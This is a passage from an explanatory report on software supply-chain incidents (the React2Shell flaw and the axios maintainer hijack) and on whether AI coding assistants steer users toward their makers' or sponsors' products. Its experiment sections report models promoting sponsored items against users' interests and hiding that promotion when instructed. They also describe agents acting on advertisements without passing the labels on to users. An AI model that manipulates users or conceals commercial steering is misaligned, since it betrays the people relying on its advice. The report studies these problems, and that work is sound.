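Attackers also moved quickly, trying to exploit the flaw within hours of the announcement, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. ThaiCERT's *"React2Shell" Vulnerability Actively Exploited* reports attempted attacks from more than 180 internet addresses in the first 24 hours and says more than 77,000 servers were at risk. Many separate groups were using the flaw within days, according to JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026).

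The potential exposure was much larger than the confirmed damage. Wiz's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* found vulnerable copies in 39% of cloud environments, but an environment counts even if only one of its many servers has the flaw. Security Boulevard's *Exploitation Efforts Against Critical React2Shell Flaw Accelerate* (2025) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks confirmed early on that more than 30 organisations were affected. That number surely grew. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 React2Shell vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) attributes most of the successful attacks it detected to security teams testing systems. Most of the software used by real attackers mined cryptocurrency on the victims' servers.

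Differences between React users also limited the damage, as Schneier would have expected. The Stack's *React2Shell FUD loathing and mass exploitation* notes that the flaw affected only React 19 and newer versions of Next.js with a particular feature in use. Projects that had put off upgrading were unaffected, although old versions are ordinarily a security problem.

The defence also had a shared weak point in Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Its attempt to protect them led to a widespread outage, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025).

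The incident also brought the extra scrutiny that defenders of shared components promise. Researchers testing the fixes found three more flaws within about a week, according to BeyondMachines' *New React Server vulnerabilities reported enable denial of service attacks*. None of the three let an attacker run code on the server. This is decent evidence that attention improves popular software, but much of it came after attackers had begun exploiting the main flaw.

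### The axios hijack of March 2026

JavaScript programs use the axios library to send requests over the internet. An attacker targeted the library by tricking its lead maintainer; the code itself had no relevant flaw. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account at length. The attacker posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message claiming that something on their computer was out of date. Installing the "update" gave the attacker control of the computer and access to the maintainer's npm account.

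The attacker published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on March 31. It differed from the real one mainly in requiring an extra package, plain-crypto-js. npm can run a package's script after installing it, and the script in plain-crypto-js downloaded a program that let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the first confirmed infection to 89 seconds after publication.

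Outside researchers detected the attack at about 01:00. People posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used the stolen account to delete them. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, had too few permissions to lock the attacker out and contacted npm directly. npm removed both malicious versions at 03:15, less than three hours after the first one appeared.

Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that axios is in about 80% of cloud and code environments and is downloaded about 100 million times a week. Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of affected environments. If "affected" means every environment with axios, the code ran in about 2.4% of all environments, which is far below 80% but still a large number for an attack that lasted three hours.

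Project settings explain much of that difference. A project that accepted any axios version from 1.13.6 up to 2.0 could receive the malicious 1.14.1, while a project that required exactly 1.13.6 could not. SANS, a security training organisation, says that projects that fixed their versions or blocked automatic installation scripts were protected.

Bugs in the malware also happened to limit the damage. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, found that on Windows the malware arranged to restart at each login but never contacted the attacker for commands. On Linux, it sent lists of files and then crashed in the isolated environments where much automated installation takes place. A more careful attacker could have done more damage in the same three hours.

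| | React flaw | axios hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Programming error | Stolen maintainer account |
| Reach | Vulnerable copies in 39% of cloud environments | Library in about 80% of cloud and code environments |
| Detection | After three further releases | About 40 minutes |
| Repair at the source, after detection | Four days | Just over two hours |
| Work left for users | Install the new version | Look for malware and replace exposed passwords and keys |

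Both problems affected more software because the components were widely shared, but the central fix helped more in the axios case. Once npm had removed the bad versions, no new installation could fetch them. With React, every owner still had to update, and attackers could learn from the announcement where to look. A shared component is therefore most dangerous when one attack works on ordinary installations and each owner has to act before attackers exploit them.

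Delaying the installation of new versions would also have helped in one incident and hurt in the other. Tafani-Dereeper recommends setting the installer to skip very new versions, and a wait of even one day would have avoided the malicious axios release. The same wait would have left React sites open during the first day of attacks, unless their owners made an exception for the security fix. If most assistants chose the same default, whether waiting or updating immediately, they would also spread its weakness.

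### Did coding assistants make these incidents worse?

AI coding assistants plausibly increased the number of sites exposed to the React flaw, but nobody has shown that they did. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 recommended Next.js for new applications four months before the flaw became public, and React is common in the code that agents submit to existing projects. Some vulnerable sites therefore probably use React or Next.js because an assistant suggested it. But React was already popular before coding agents existed, and no study has compared the number of vulnerable sites with the number there would have been without assistants.

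Assistants could also have reduced exposure to React's flaw. When models name a library version from memory, they often choose an old one, at least in Python, and old enough versions of React did not have the flaw. Agents that installed the latest release before the announcement would have increased exposure. After the announcement, agents could have helped owners update faster, but no one has measured that either.

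*If Your AI Agent Ran npm install During the Axios Attack*, by grith, argues that agents increased the danger because they run the installer and move on, while a person might notice an unexpected package. But grith concedes that a person probably wouldn't notice. It reports that the malware contacted the attacker 1.1 seconds into one installation, which is too soon for someone watching the screen to stop it.

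A better argument is that agents install packages more often and, as in Ong and Vikati's security tests, may not pin them to specific versions. This could have worsened the axios attack if agents ran a large share of the installations during those three hours, but that is still conjecture because the incident reports don't separate agents' installations from people's. An agent that wrote its own request code would have avoided the malicious package.

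Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Axios Supply Chain Attack* that the compromise reached the system OpenAI uses to sign the Mac version of its coding agent, Codex. The signature lets a computer check that the program comes from OpenAI. The incident shows that agents' makers depend on some of the same packages as their users, but not that the attacker altered Codex. A successful attack on an agent's installer could reach many projects whose code has nothing else in common.

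### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several assistants would give some protection if every model made different errors. Kahn and Hastings (2026) tested this in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* by asking ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini for three Python scripts each: one to collect product prices from websites, one to email a list of people, and one to sort files into folders. They then had Claude Code review the nine scripts for security problems.

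The review produced 45 findings, which Claude Code merged into 17 types of flaw. Nine appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two. For example, all three email scripts inserted data from a file into messages without adequate checks.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers told Claude Code to report no more than five problems per script, and it reported exactly five every time, so the assistants were bound to get similar totals. ChatGPT's code had 13 of the 17 types, Copilot's had 14 and Gemini's had 12. If each assistant's flaws had fallen at random among the 17 types, the expected number common to all three would be

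17 × (13/17) × (14/17) × (12/17) ≈ 7.6

Nine is only slightly more than that, but this calculation treats the 17 types as the only possible ones. With a longer list, the overlap would look less like chance.

Some flaws also come from the request. A script that opens any web address the user supplies is likely to lack a check on that address, whoever writes it. Kahn and Hastings collected each script only once and had no scripts from human programmers, so they can't show whether models' scripts resemble one another more than people's do. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so comparing it with ChatGPT is a poor way to test whether independently developed assistants share flaws.

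In the earlier tests, models from different companies invented the same package names and chose the same flawed library versions. Those results are better evidence of shared errors, because names and version numbers are easy to check. How much the models' errors overlap in custom code is still unknown.

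## Who gains from steering recommendations, and has it happened?

Who profits from a shared component doesn't change its security risk, but it may affect whether an assistant recommends it. Some makers of assistants also sell hosting or own developer tools, and any maker could charge companies that do to recommend their products.

### The biased adviser

A financial adviser who earns a commission on one fund has a reason to recommend it even when another fund would suit the client better. An assistant's maker is in a similar position if it earns more from one hosting service than from the others. A simple model shows when steering pays. Let b be the maker's extra profit from each user it steers, q the chance that the user notices a worse result and leaves, and L the profit the maker loses when a user leaves. Steering pays if

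b > q × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is $30 a year and L is $200. Steering then pays if fewer than 15% of steered users leave. If the recommended host charges twice as much as its rivals, perhaps 40% of users will see the bill and leave, which costs the maker an average of $80 per steered user. If the host is worse only in a way few people check, such as how often it backs up data, perhaps 2% will leave, and the average cost is $4.

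Users' ability to check results protects them much better in some areas than in others. A developer can easily compare prices, but may never learn whether another login library would have been safer. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Many of an agent's choices are credence goods for a user who doesn't read code.

Competition lets dissatisfied users switch to another assistant. This helps less if every maker steers users towards its own services, because the new assistant will be biased too.

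A maker's concern for its reputation can protect even users who check nothing. Suppose the maker steers 10,000 users in the hard-to-check case, gaining $300,000 and losing $40,000 from the few who notice. If there is also a 50% chance that an outside researcher exposes the practice and 5,000 customers leave, the added expected loss is 0.5 × 5,000 × $200 = $500,000. This exceeds the $260,000 net gain, so steering loses money on average.

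These restraints are all weak when the maker's service is as good as its rivals'. Users have nothing to complain about, so the maker risks little by recommending its own service every time. This hurts competing companies, and it hurts users only later, if the lack of competition leads to higher prices or worse products.

A company can also steer users without deciding to. If it tests several versions of an agent and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it may select a version that favours its own services.

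### Who has something to gain?

| Who | How a recommendation pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A maker with a cloud business | Customers pay for hosting every month | Google, Amazon, Microsoft |
| A maker that hosts the applications its agent builds | Customers have a reason to keep subscribing | OpenAI, through ChatGPT Sites |
| A maker that owns a free developer tool | Indirectly, through influence over the tool and its users | Anthropic, with Bun |
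| An advertiser | More sales, part of which pays the maker for placement | Any company that sells to developers |
| A vendor that hires a consultant | More sales, but the fee goes to the consultant | Amplifying's customers |

A company's interest in steering recommendations is only a reason to look for it, and the evidence can support three different claims. The first is documented payment, where a contract, invoice or admission shows that a provider paid for placement, as court records show for Google's search deals. No comparable evidence has become public about coding assistants' choice of libraries or hosts. The second is self-promotion, where a maker's product directs users to something the maker owns. The product's own documentation may be enough to prove this. The third is an unexplained preference, which is a gap in test results that nobody has traced to a cause. The vertical integration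 bias that Catal and colleagues measured is in this third group because they did not find the reason for it.

### Makers are buying developer tools

Anthropic announced on December 2, 2025 that it was buying Bun (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*). Like the older Node.js, Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. It can also install libraries and run tests.

Anthropic had a good reason to buy Bun even if Claude Code never recommended it to anyone, because the purchase gave the company control of software that one of its main products depended on. Claude Code had used Bun since July 2025, Willison notes, and by November Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic credits Bun with helping Claude Code's infrastructure grow and says that work with Bun's developers led directly to a new installer.

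In the announcement, Anthropic also promised to keep Bun open source and to keep investing in making it the tool "of choice" for JavaScript developers. Bun is free, so Anthropic earns nothing directly when a new project adopts it. Wider use could still help Anthropic by attracting outside contributors and exposing faults that would otherwise affect Claude Code. These gains are harder to value than the income from monthly hosting bills, and probably smaller.

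OpenAI (2026) announced on March 19 that it would buy Astral, which makes three tools for Python programmers. uv installs libraries and manages the environments that programs run in, Ruff checks and formats code, and ty looks for mismatched data types. The purchase was subject to regulatory approval, and the two companies were to remain independent until it closed. OpenAI plans to keep supporting the open-source tools and to explore closer links between them and Codex. Astral says the three tools together are downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month.

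SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, also bought the coding tool Cursor that year. By early December it had renamed the product Grok Build, DevOps.com reported. This purchase creates a different conflict of interest. Cursor let its users choose among models from several companies, and SpaceX now has a reason to favour its own Grok models, whatever libraries they recommend.

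Permissive licences limit an owner's power over a free tool. *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (Willison, 2026) points out that they let anyone copy the code and continue it as a separate project, known as a fork. If OpenAI made uv worse for users of rival agents, other developers could maintain their own version. However, agents might weaken this protection. A fork would start with a new name and few examples online, and agents that had learned to recommend uv would probably keep recommending the original for some time.

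### Does Claude Code choose Bun because Anthropic owns it?

In Ong's March 2026 test, Claude Code picked Bun in 63% of the relevant answers and Codex picked it in 13%. Both choices can be reasonable, as the answers to one question show. A user with a Next.js project asked which program should run its JavaScript and whether there was "something faster". Claude Code recommended Bun for its speed but added that the Next.js server would still run on Node.js. Codex recommended staying with Node.js because the hosting company Vercel still listed its support for Bun as a beta, but suggested trying Bun for installing libraries. The two answers agreed on much of the substance but count as one pick for Bun and one for Node.js.

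The timing also counts against the idea that the purchase caused the preference. Amplifying lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.6, the model in the test, and Anthropic announced the purchase in December, so the model can't have learned from that data that Anthropic owned Bun. Later stages of training or the instructions that come with Claude Code could still have favoured Bun, although Ong found no list of preferred tools in Claude Code's system prompt.

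Cause and effect could also run the other way. Anthropic's engineers used Bun and found that it worked well with their agent, and the company then bought it. If the model already wrote good code for Bun, that could explain both the purchase and the recommendations.

Statsig, the OpenAI product that only Codex chose, raises the same problem. In one pair of answers, Codex recommended Statsig, listed ten web pages as sources and gave the free allowance as 2 million events. Claude Code ranked Statsig fourth, listed no sources and gave the free allowance as 500 million events a month. At least one of those numbers is probably wrong or out of date. Differences in what the agents look up can therefore lead to different recommendations even if neither agent favors its owner's products. But Claude Code's figure was the more generous one here, so it doesn't explain the low ranking.

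The two agents also differ widely on products that neither of their makers owns, such as Twilio (34 percentage points) and Cloudflare Workers (40). The 50-point gap for Bun is larger, but it comes from only five phrasings in two projects. Since large gaps occur without ownership, the Bun gap is weak evidence that ownership is the cause.

Other results don't fit the idea that models simply favor their maker's products. In the July test of Chinese models, Ong and Vikati found that Kimi K3 most often recommended Claude, a competitor's model, for a program that needed a language model. The evidence on Claude Code is contradictory. The newsletter The Agentic Engineer reports that Claude Code chose OpenAI's library for calling models more often than Anthropic's, while *The Quiet Bundling* found the opposite. The second result deserves more weight because it comes from an experiment designed to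 answer the question, but a different version of Claude Code could behave differently.

### The Python tools that both agents choose

On the day OpenAI announced the Astral deal, Amplifying began to test whether OpenAI's agent favoured Astral's tools. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy*, asked Claude Code and Codex 35 questions about Python tools in each of three projects. They asked each question three times per project, which gave 315 answers per agent. None of the questions named a tool.

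| Share of all picks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff | 49% | 45% |
| uv | 28% | 28% |

Ruff and uv together received 75% of the picks. The agents chose Ruff in every answer about checking code for errors and in 93% of answers about formatting it, and they chose uv in 93% of answers about managing libraries. Anthropic's agent chose Ruff slightly more often than OpenAI's did.

Ong and Vikati chose seven categories of job that suit Astral's tools, so the 75% is not a share of Python software in general. In several questions they also asked for the "best", "modern" or "fastest" option, which favours tools known for their speed. But both agents received the same questions, so the wording matters less when comparing them.

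Astral's third tool, the type checker ty, didn't benefit. When a user asked for the best type checker, both agents recommended Microsoft's Pyright, and Codex mentioned ty only as a promising option still in beta. This was one question, and both models were trained before the deal, so the answers show only that Codex had no obvious preference for Astral at the time.

The result is more useful as a baseline. If Codex starts to choose Astral's tools more often than Claude Code does, researchers can compare the new gap with the small one from March. They have no such measurement for Bun from before Anthropic bought it, so the Bun result is hard to interpret.

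The study also shows that an AI company can gain from defaults without steering anyone, by buying the tools that agents already pick. Rival agents chose Ruff and uv most of the time, so buying Astral would give OpenAI influence over tools that Claude Code's users also depend on. A test for favouritism would find nothing in that case, because both agents would make the same choice.

### Dots and ChatGPT Sites

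Free tools benefit their owners only indirectly, but hosting ties the customer to a service. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as agents that keep working on a user's projects in the background. The following week, Amplifying reported that it had given Dots and Meta's agent, Muse, the same request to build an application. Dots published its work through ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's own hosting service. Muse built servers, databases and login systems in four different combinations of tools, but ran them locally. It tried to make them public through tunnels, which forward visitors from a public address to a private machine, but never finished doing so.

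Publishing through ChatGPT Sites promotes OpenAI's own product, but it also helps the user. Someone who wants a public website is better off with Dots' result than with Muse's, at least on the first day. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Dots passed over a better host. To test that, researchers would need to give Dots working accounts with several hosts and see whether it still chose OpenAI's.

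OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* explains that ChatGPT users can reach the service by naming it in a request or just by including the word "website". Users who name the service have chosen the host themselves, but someone who only mentions a website may not realise that the request also determines where the site will run.

The same guide shows how hard it would be to leave:

| Part of the site | What the owner can do |
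|---|---|
| Address | Use the default one from OpenAI or, where available, connect a domain they already own |
| Source code | Ask Codex to export it |
| Database and uploaded files | No built-in way to back them up together and restore them in a new site |
| Earlier versions | Restore the code, but not the data |

An owner can move a site's code off Sites fairly easily, though the code may need changes because Sites produces programs for Cloudflare's platform and uses Cloudflare's database and file storage. Moving the data is harder. OpenAI says an owner who has exported the records can use them to rebuild the site by hand. This makes Sites a clearer case of lock-in than anything in VIBench, whose test projects had no stored data. Moving the data would get harder with more customer records, up to the limit of 10 gigabytes for each site's database.

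Building a site uses part of a customer's Codex allowance, but OpenAI currently waives hosting charges for Enterprise customers. Free hosting is a common way to attract customers, and it means an organisation may build its internal tools on Sites before it knows what they will cost to run.

OpenAI doesn't supply every part of Sites. Site owners who want to take payments must connect an outside payment company, and an agent's recommendation can still influence which one they choose. Cloudflare gains business from Sites because OpenAI chose it once for everyone, so no user or agent compared it with other providers.

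### The tips in Copilot's pull requests

The incident that looked most like advertising involved no known payment. In March 2026, developers noticed that GitHub Copilot had added a promotional tip to pull requests. The tip, which appeared in more than 11,000 pull requests, recommended starting Copilot tasks from Raycast, an application for opening programs and running commands from the keyboard.

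GitHub withdrew the tips after developers objected. It said a logic error had made a product tip appear in the wrong place, and that this was not advertising. Raycast denied having a marketing deal with GitHub.

Those statements come from the two companies with the most to lose, but they are plausible. The tip promoted a way of using Copilot, so GitHub had a reason to display it without payment from Raycast. Products often show tips about their own features, but developers objected to this one because it appeared in the description of their own work, where colleagues might think they had written it.

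The tip did not change which libraries or services the code used, so it isn't an example of steering. It does show that concern for reputation can restrain a company. Anyone could search GitHub for the sentence and count the results, and GitHub backed down quickly. A preference for one database host would be much harder to expose, because the thousands of programs it affected would look ordinary and share no sentence to search for.

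### Paying to get chosen

Vendors can also influence an assistant's picks by paying for advice instead of paying its maker, much as companies hire consultants to raise their websites in search results. Amplifying sells two such products. One measures how often agents choose a client's product, what they choose instead and why, and recommends changes. The other tests whether an agent does better on the same task after the client changes its documentation or tools.

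This money doesn't guarantee placement, and some of the changes help users. If clearer documentation lets an agent connect to a payment service without errors, the user gets a working program sooner. But a vendor could also reword its product's description so that agents pick the product more often, without improving it. In experiments by Blankenstein and colleagues, swapping two services' descriptions moved about a third of one model's picks, which suggests that this can work. The number of recommendations would go up in both cases, so the vendor's customers can't tell from a simple count whether the product has improved.

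### What models do when an option is sponsored

Direct advertising would be simpler to arrange, because the company that runs an assistant can put a sponsor's name in the model's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models situations in which one option was better for the company running the chatbot and another was better for the user. Most models put the company's interest first in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored option 94% of the time in a test where doing so disrupted the user's purchase.

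The study shows that a company could steer users without retraining a model, because some models will do so when their instructions mention a sponsor. The study created this conflict of interest itself and doesn't show that any maker gives its coding assistant such instructions. It tested consumer purchases, so the percentages don't carry over to libraries or databases.

Users may not notice when recommendations are steered. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled ones or with unlabelled ones woven into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a q that is low until users are told.

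### What the makers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published commitments about advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertisements. It promised that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers would not include product placements from other companies unless the user had asked for them. It kept the option to change the policy, but said it would explain why if it did.

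OpenAI, by contrast, began testing ads in ChatGPT that same month. In principles published in January, it promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. A developer on a plan with ads might therefore see one from a hosting company below an answer about hosting, but the payment should not affect which host the answer recommends.

Outsiders can check whether an advertisement is labeled far more easily than whether advertisers influenced an assistant's answer. If a sponsor's share of recommendations rose after it began to advertise, that would be suspicious, but the sponsor might also have improved its product or documentation in the same months.

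The advertising promises also leave out most of the interests described above, because the promises concern payments from other companies. Anthropic could keep its promise while Claude Code favoured Bun, and OpenAI could keep its own while ChatGPT published every website through Sites. The two companies' rules against self-favouritism, which Finke and Casper quote, come closest to covering those cases. But those rules govern how a model should behave when it has a choice, so they have much less force when the product offers it only one place to publish.

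## Should default recommendations be disclosed?

A user has little way to check whether a maker keeps its promises about steering, so one proposal is that assistants should reveal more when they make a choice. That could mean several different things. Suppose an agent building a web application adds a database from Northbase, an invented hosting company. Its message to the user could include any of these sentences:

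| What the agent discloses | What the message could say |
|---|---|
| The fact that it made a choice | "You didn't name a database, so I picked Northbase." |
| The alternatives | "Southbase, or PostgreSQL on your own server, would also work." |
| The reasons | "Northbase has a free plan and works with your login service." |
| An ownership tie | "The company that makes this assistant owns part of Northbase." |
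| A payment | "Northbase pays that company $5 for each new project." |

The software around the model can detect a new database by comparing the project before and after the model's changes, so it can report the choice even if the model's reply omits it. The assistant's maker knows about payment and ownership ties between companies, but the model may not have that information. Disclosing the reasons for a choice relies on the model's account of its own behaviour, which is much harder to check.

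### What the law requires

None of the main EU and US rules was written with coding assistants in mind. It is unclear how far they apply to these tools, and the interpretations below are untested.

The closest EU rule concerns paid search results. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019) requires a company that shows consumers search results to tell them if a seller has paid for a higher position, whether directly or indirectly, such as through a higher commission on each sale. Member states have had to apply the rule since May 28, 2022.

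The rule fits coding assistants badly. It is part of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession, so it may protect a hobbyist but not a professional developer. Asking which database to use is arguably a search query, but asking for an online shop and getting Northbase along with it probably isn't. The rule covers only payment, so it doesn't require disclosure when an assistant favours its maker's database without being paid. The directive's general ban on misleading omissions might cover a hidden ownership tie, but only for consumers.

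Companies that let consumers search among several sellers must also describe the main criteria behind their rankings, though they don't have to reveal their algorithms. The maker of an assistant might struggle to write even a general description, because much of what drives models' choices is still unexplained.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that sell through online platforms. Its ranking article, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires platforms and search engines to publish their main ranking criteria.

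The Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure by banning very large platforms, known as gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above competitors' similar products. The first gatekeepers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, had to comply from March 2024, but only for services the European Commission has designated, such as Google Search.

Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, argues that AI agents currently fall outside that regulation. A platform counts as an intermediary only if it has contracts with both buyers and sellers, and an agent can use a seller's website without one. A chatbot counts as a search engine only if it refers to outside websites. On that reading, an agent's answer is closer to a search result if it lists web pages as sources. The regulation also has a category for virtual assistants, which might fit coding agents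 better.

Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to choose what people see. This requirement applies to services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, so it probably doesn't cover private coding sessions.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including those that affect people at work. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies this ban to endorsements. Anyone who endorses a product must clearly disclose a payment or ownership tie that a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect. Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable, so a notice behind a "more" link doesn't qualify. A line in a coding agent's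 long command log probably wouldn't either.

The Federal Trade Commission's guides (2025) include an example similar to a coding assistant's list of database hosts. A website ranks headphones and takes money from manufacturers for higher positions. The agency considers this deceptive even if the site discloses the payments, because they determine the ranking. It also considers a ranking misleading if it places some sellers higher because of their relationship with the site.

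If the same reasoning applies to assistants, disclosure would not excuse ranking a host first because it paid. But the guides define an endorser as a person, group or institution, and it is unclear whether an assistant's answer counts as its maker's opinion. These rules are even harder to apply to a preference that the maker never intended.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the settings of software products but not recommendations. It requires these products to have "a secure by default configuration", except under some agreements with business customers, according to the text in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). An agent that people install on their own computers is probably such a product, so its default settings would have to be secure. The application it writes is a separate product, and the application's seller probably has to make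 it secure by default. The seller may therefore be responsible if a setting exposes customers' data, even if an assistant chose that setting.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, including the rule on secure defaults, applies only from December 11, 2027, according to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers' duty to report incidents and vulnerabilities began on September 11, 2026.

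Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose to users that they are AI systems. A developer can't learn from this disclosure who gains from a recommendation.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October on a negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Commission's original proposal would repeal the 2019 regulation on platforms and businesses. The Digital Markets Act takes its definitions of intermediaries and search engines from that regulation, so lawmakers would have to write new ones. Göhsl sees this as a chance to cover AI services.

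On November 11, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive if the European Parliament and the member states approve it. The act would give people clear rights when an AI agent buys products for them, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). But it still concerns sales to consumers, so it would probably do little for professional developers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects that still need study.

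### Arguments for and against

The best argument for disclosure is that users can't object to a choice they don't know about. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study objected to a switch of provider once the researchers pointed it out. Disclosure could also help whoever reviews or maintains the code.

One objection is that people won't read the notices. A new application involves dozens of choices, and some users already let agents run tools without asking for approval. If users saw a notice about every small library, they would probably learn to ignore the one about the database. An agent may also receive a notice and not show it to the user. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that deliver advertisements to agents, and an agent could act on an advertisement without passing its label on to the user.

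Another objection is that there may be no payment to disclose. A maker could truthfully say that no provider had paid it, even though its assistant favoured the maker's own cloud service. Such a statement might make users trust the recommendation more than they should.

### Do notices about conflicts of interest help?

Research on human advisers gives reasons to doubt that disclosure helps. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes experiments in which advisers who had looked closely at a jar of coins helped other people estimate its value. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were higher. People who learned of this conflict didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose it. The paper suggests that disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate and gave them a reason to, since they expected people to discount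 their advice.

Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the listener believes it, so the error is $4. With disclosure, the adviser says $30 and the listener takes off $4, so the error grows to $6. Disclosure helps only if the listener takes off more than the adviser adds in extra exaggeration.

Other experiments found that disclosure does help. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Cain is partly defending his own earlier result, but the objection matters for coding assistants, whose recommendations are usually reasonable enough that a user has no reason to be suspicious.

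*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most relevant test with AI. The researchers had 2,012 people in the United States choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

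| How people chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so a modest benefit is possible. Salvi and colleagues also tested the two versions of the chatbot in separate studies, the unlabelled one in January 2026 and the labelled one in February.

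The models used nearly the same sales techniques with the labels as without them, though they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The labels therefore didn't make the models exaggerate much more, whereas disclosure had led Cain and colleagues' human advisers to exaggerate more. The problem was mostly that people didn't discount the advice enough.

In a political experiment, a more specific notice made a chatbot less persuasive, while a generic label did not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points with a label saying only that the content was AI-generated. Among participants who saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the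 position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The longer notice may have worked better because it described what the chatbot would try to do, while "Sponsored" shows that someone has paid. But the two experiments also differed in subject and in what they measured. The notice in the political experiment revealed a deliberate attempt at concealment, which would alarm people more than an ordinary referral fee. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. A developer who works with an agent every day would see the notices far more often than the participants did.

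### Can a model give its real reasons?

A language model generates an explanation for its choice in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match what caused the choice.

Some earlier results show a gap between what models say and how they choose. In tests by Twist and colleagues, models usually coded in a different language from the one they recommended. The models that Blankenstein and colleagues tested kept choosing their favourite services even when the descriptions were scrambled. These models had almost no useful information about the services, so any sensible reason they gave for their choices would have been hard to believe.

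Salvi and colleagues' experiment is a clearer case because the researchers know why the models promoted certain books. They had picked those books at random and told the models to promote them. Even when told to hide the promotion, the models tailored their descriptions to the reader 33 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. A sponsored book may have suited the reader, but the model promoted it because it was instructed to.

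Those models were following instructions to promote and conceal, and no one has shown that coding assistants have such instructions. An agent without them may explain its choices more accurately. None of these experiments tested the reasons agents give for choosing a library or host.

Users can still learn from an agent's stated reasons if they treat them as claims about the product. For example, anyone can check whether Northbase has a free plan, though this doesn't show whether the plan caused the agent's choice. To examine that, a tester could remove the plan from the information the agent sees and ask again.

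### Which disclosures does the evidence support?

The case for disclosure is strongest for the choice itself, mainly because reporting it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model's explanations being accurate. The notice should appear before installation and cover only choices that are hard to reverse or could expose data, such as the database, host and login system. For a security setting, it should state the practical effect, for example "any logged-in user can read every customer's orders". No experiment has tested whether such notices change developers' decisions.

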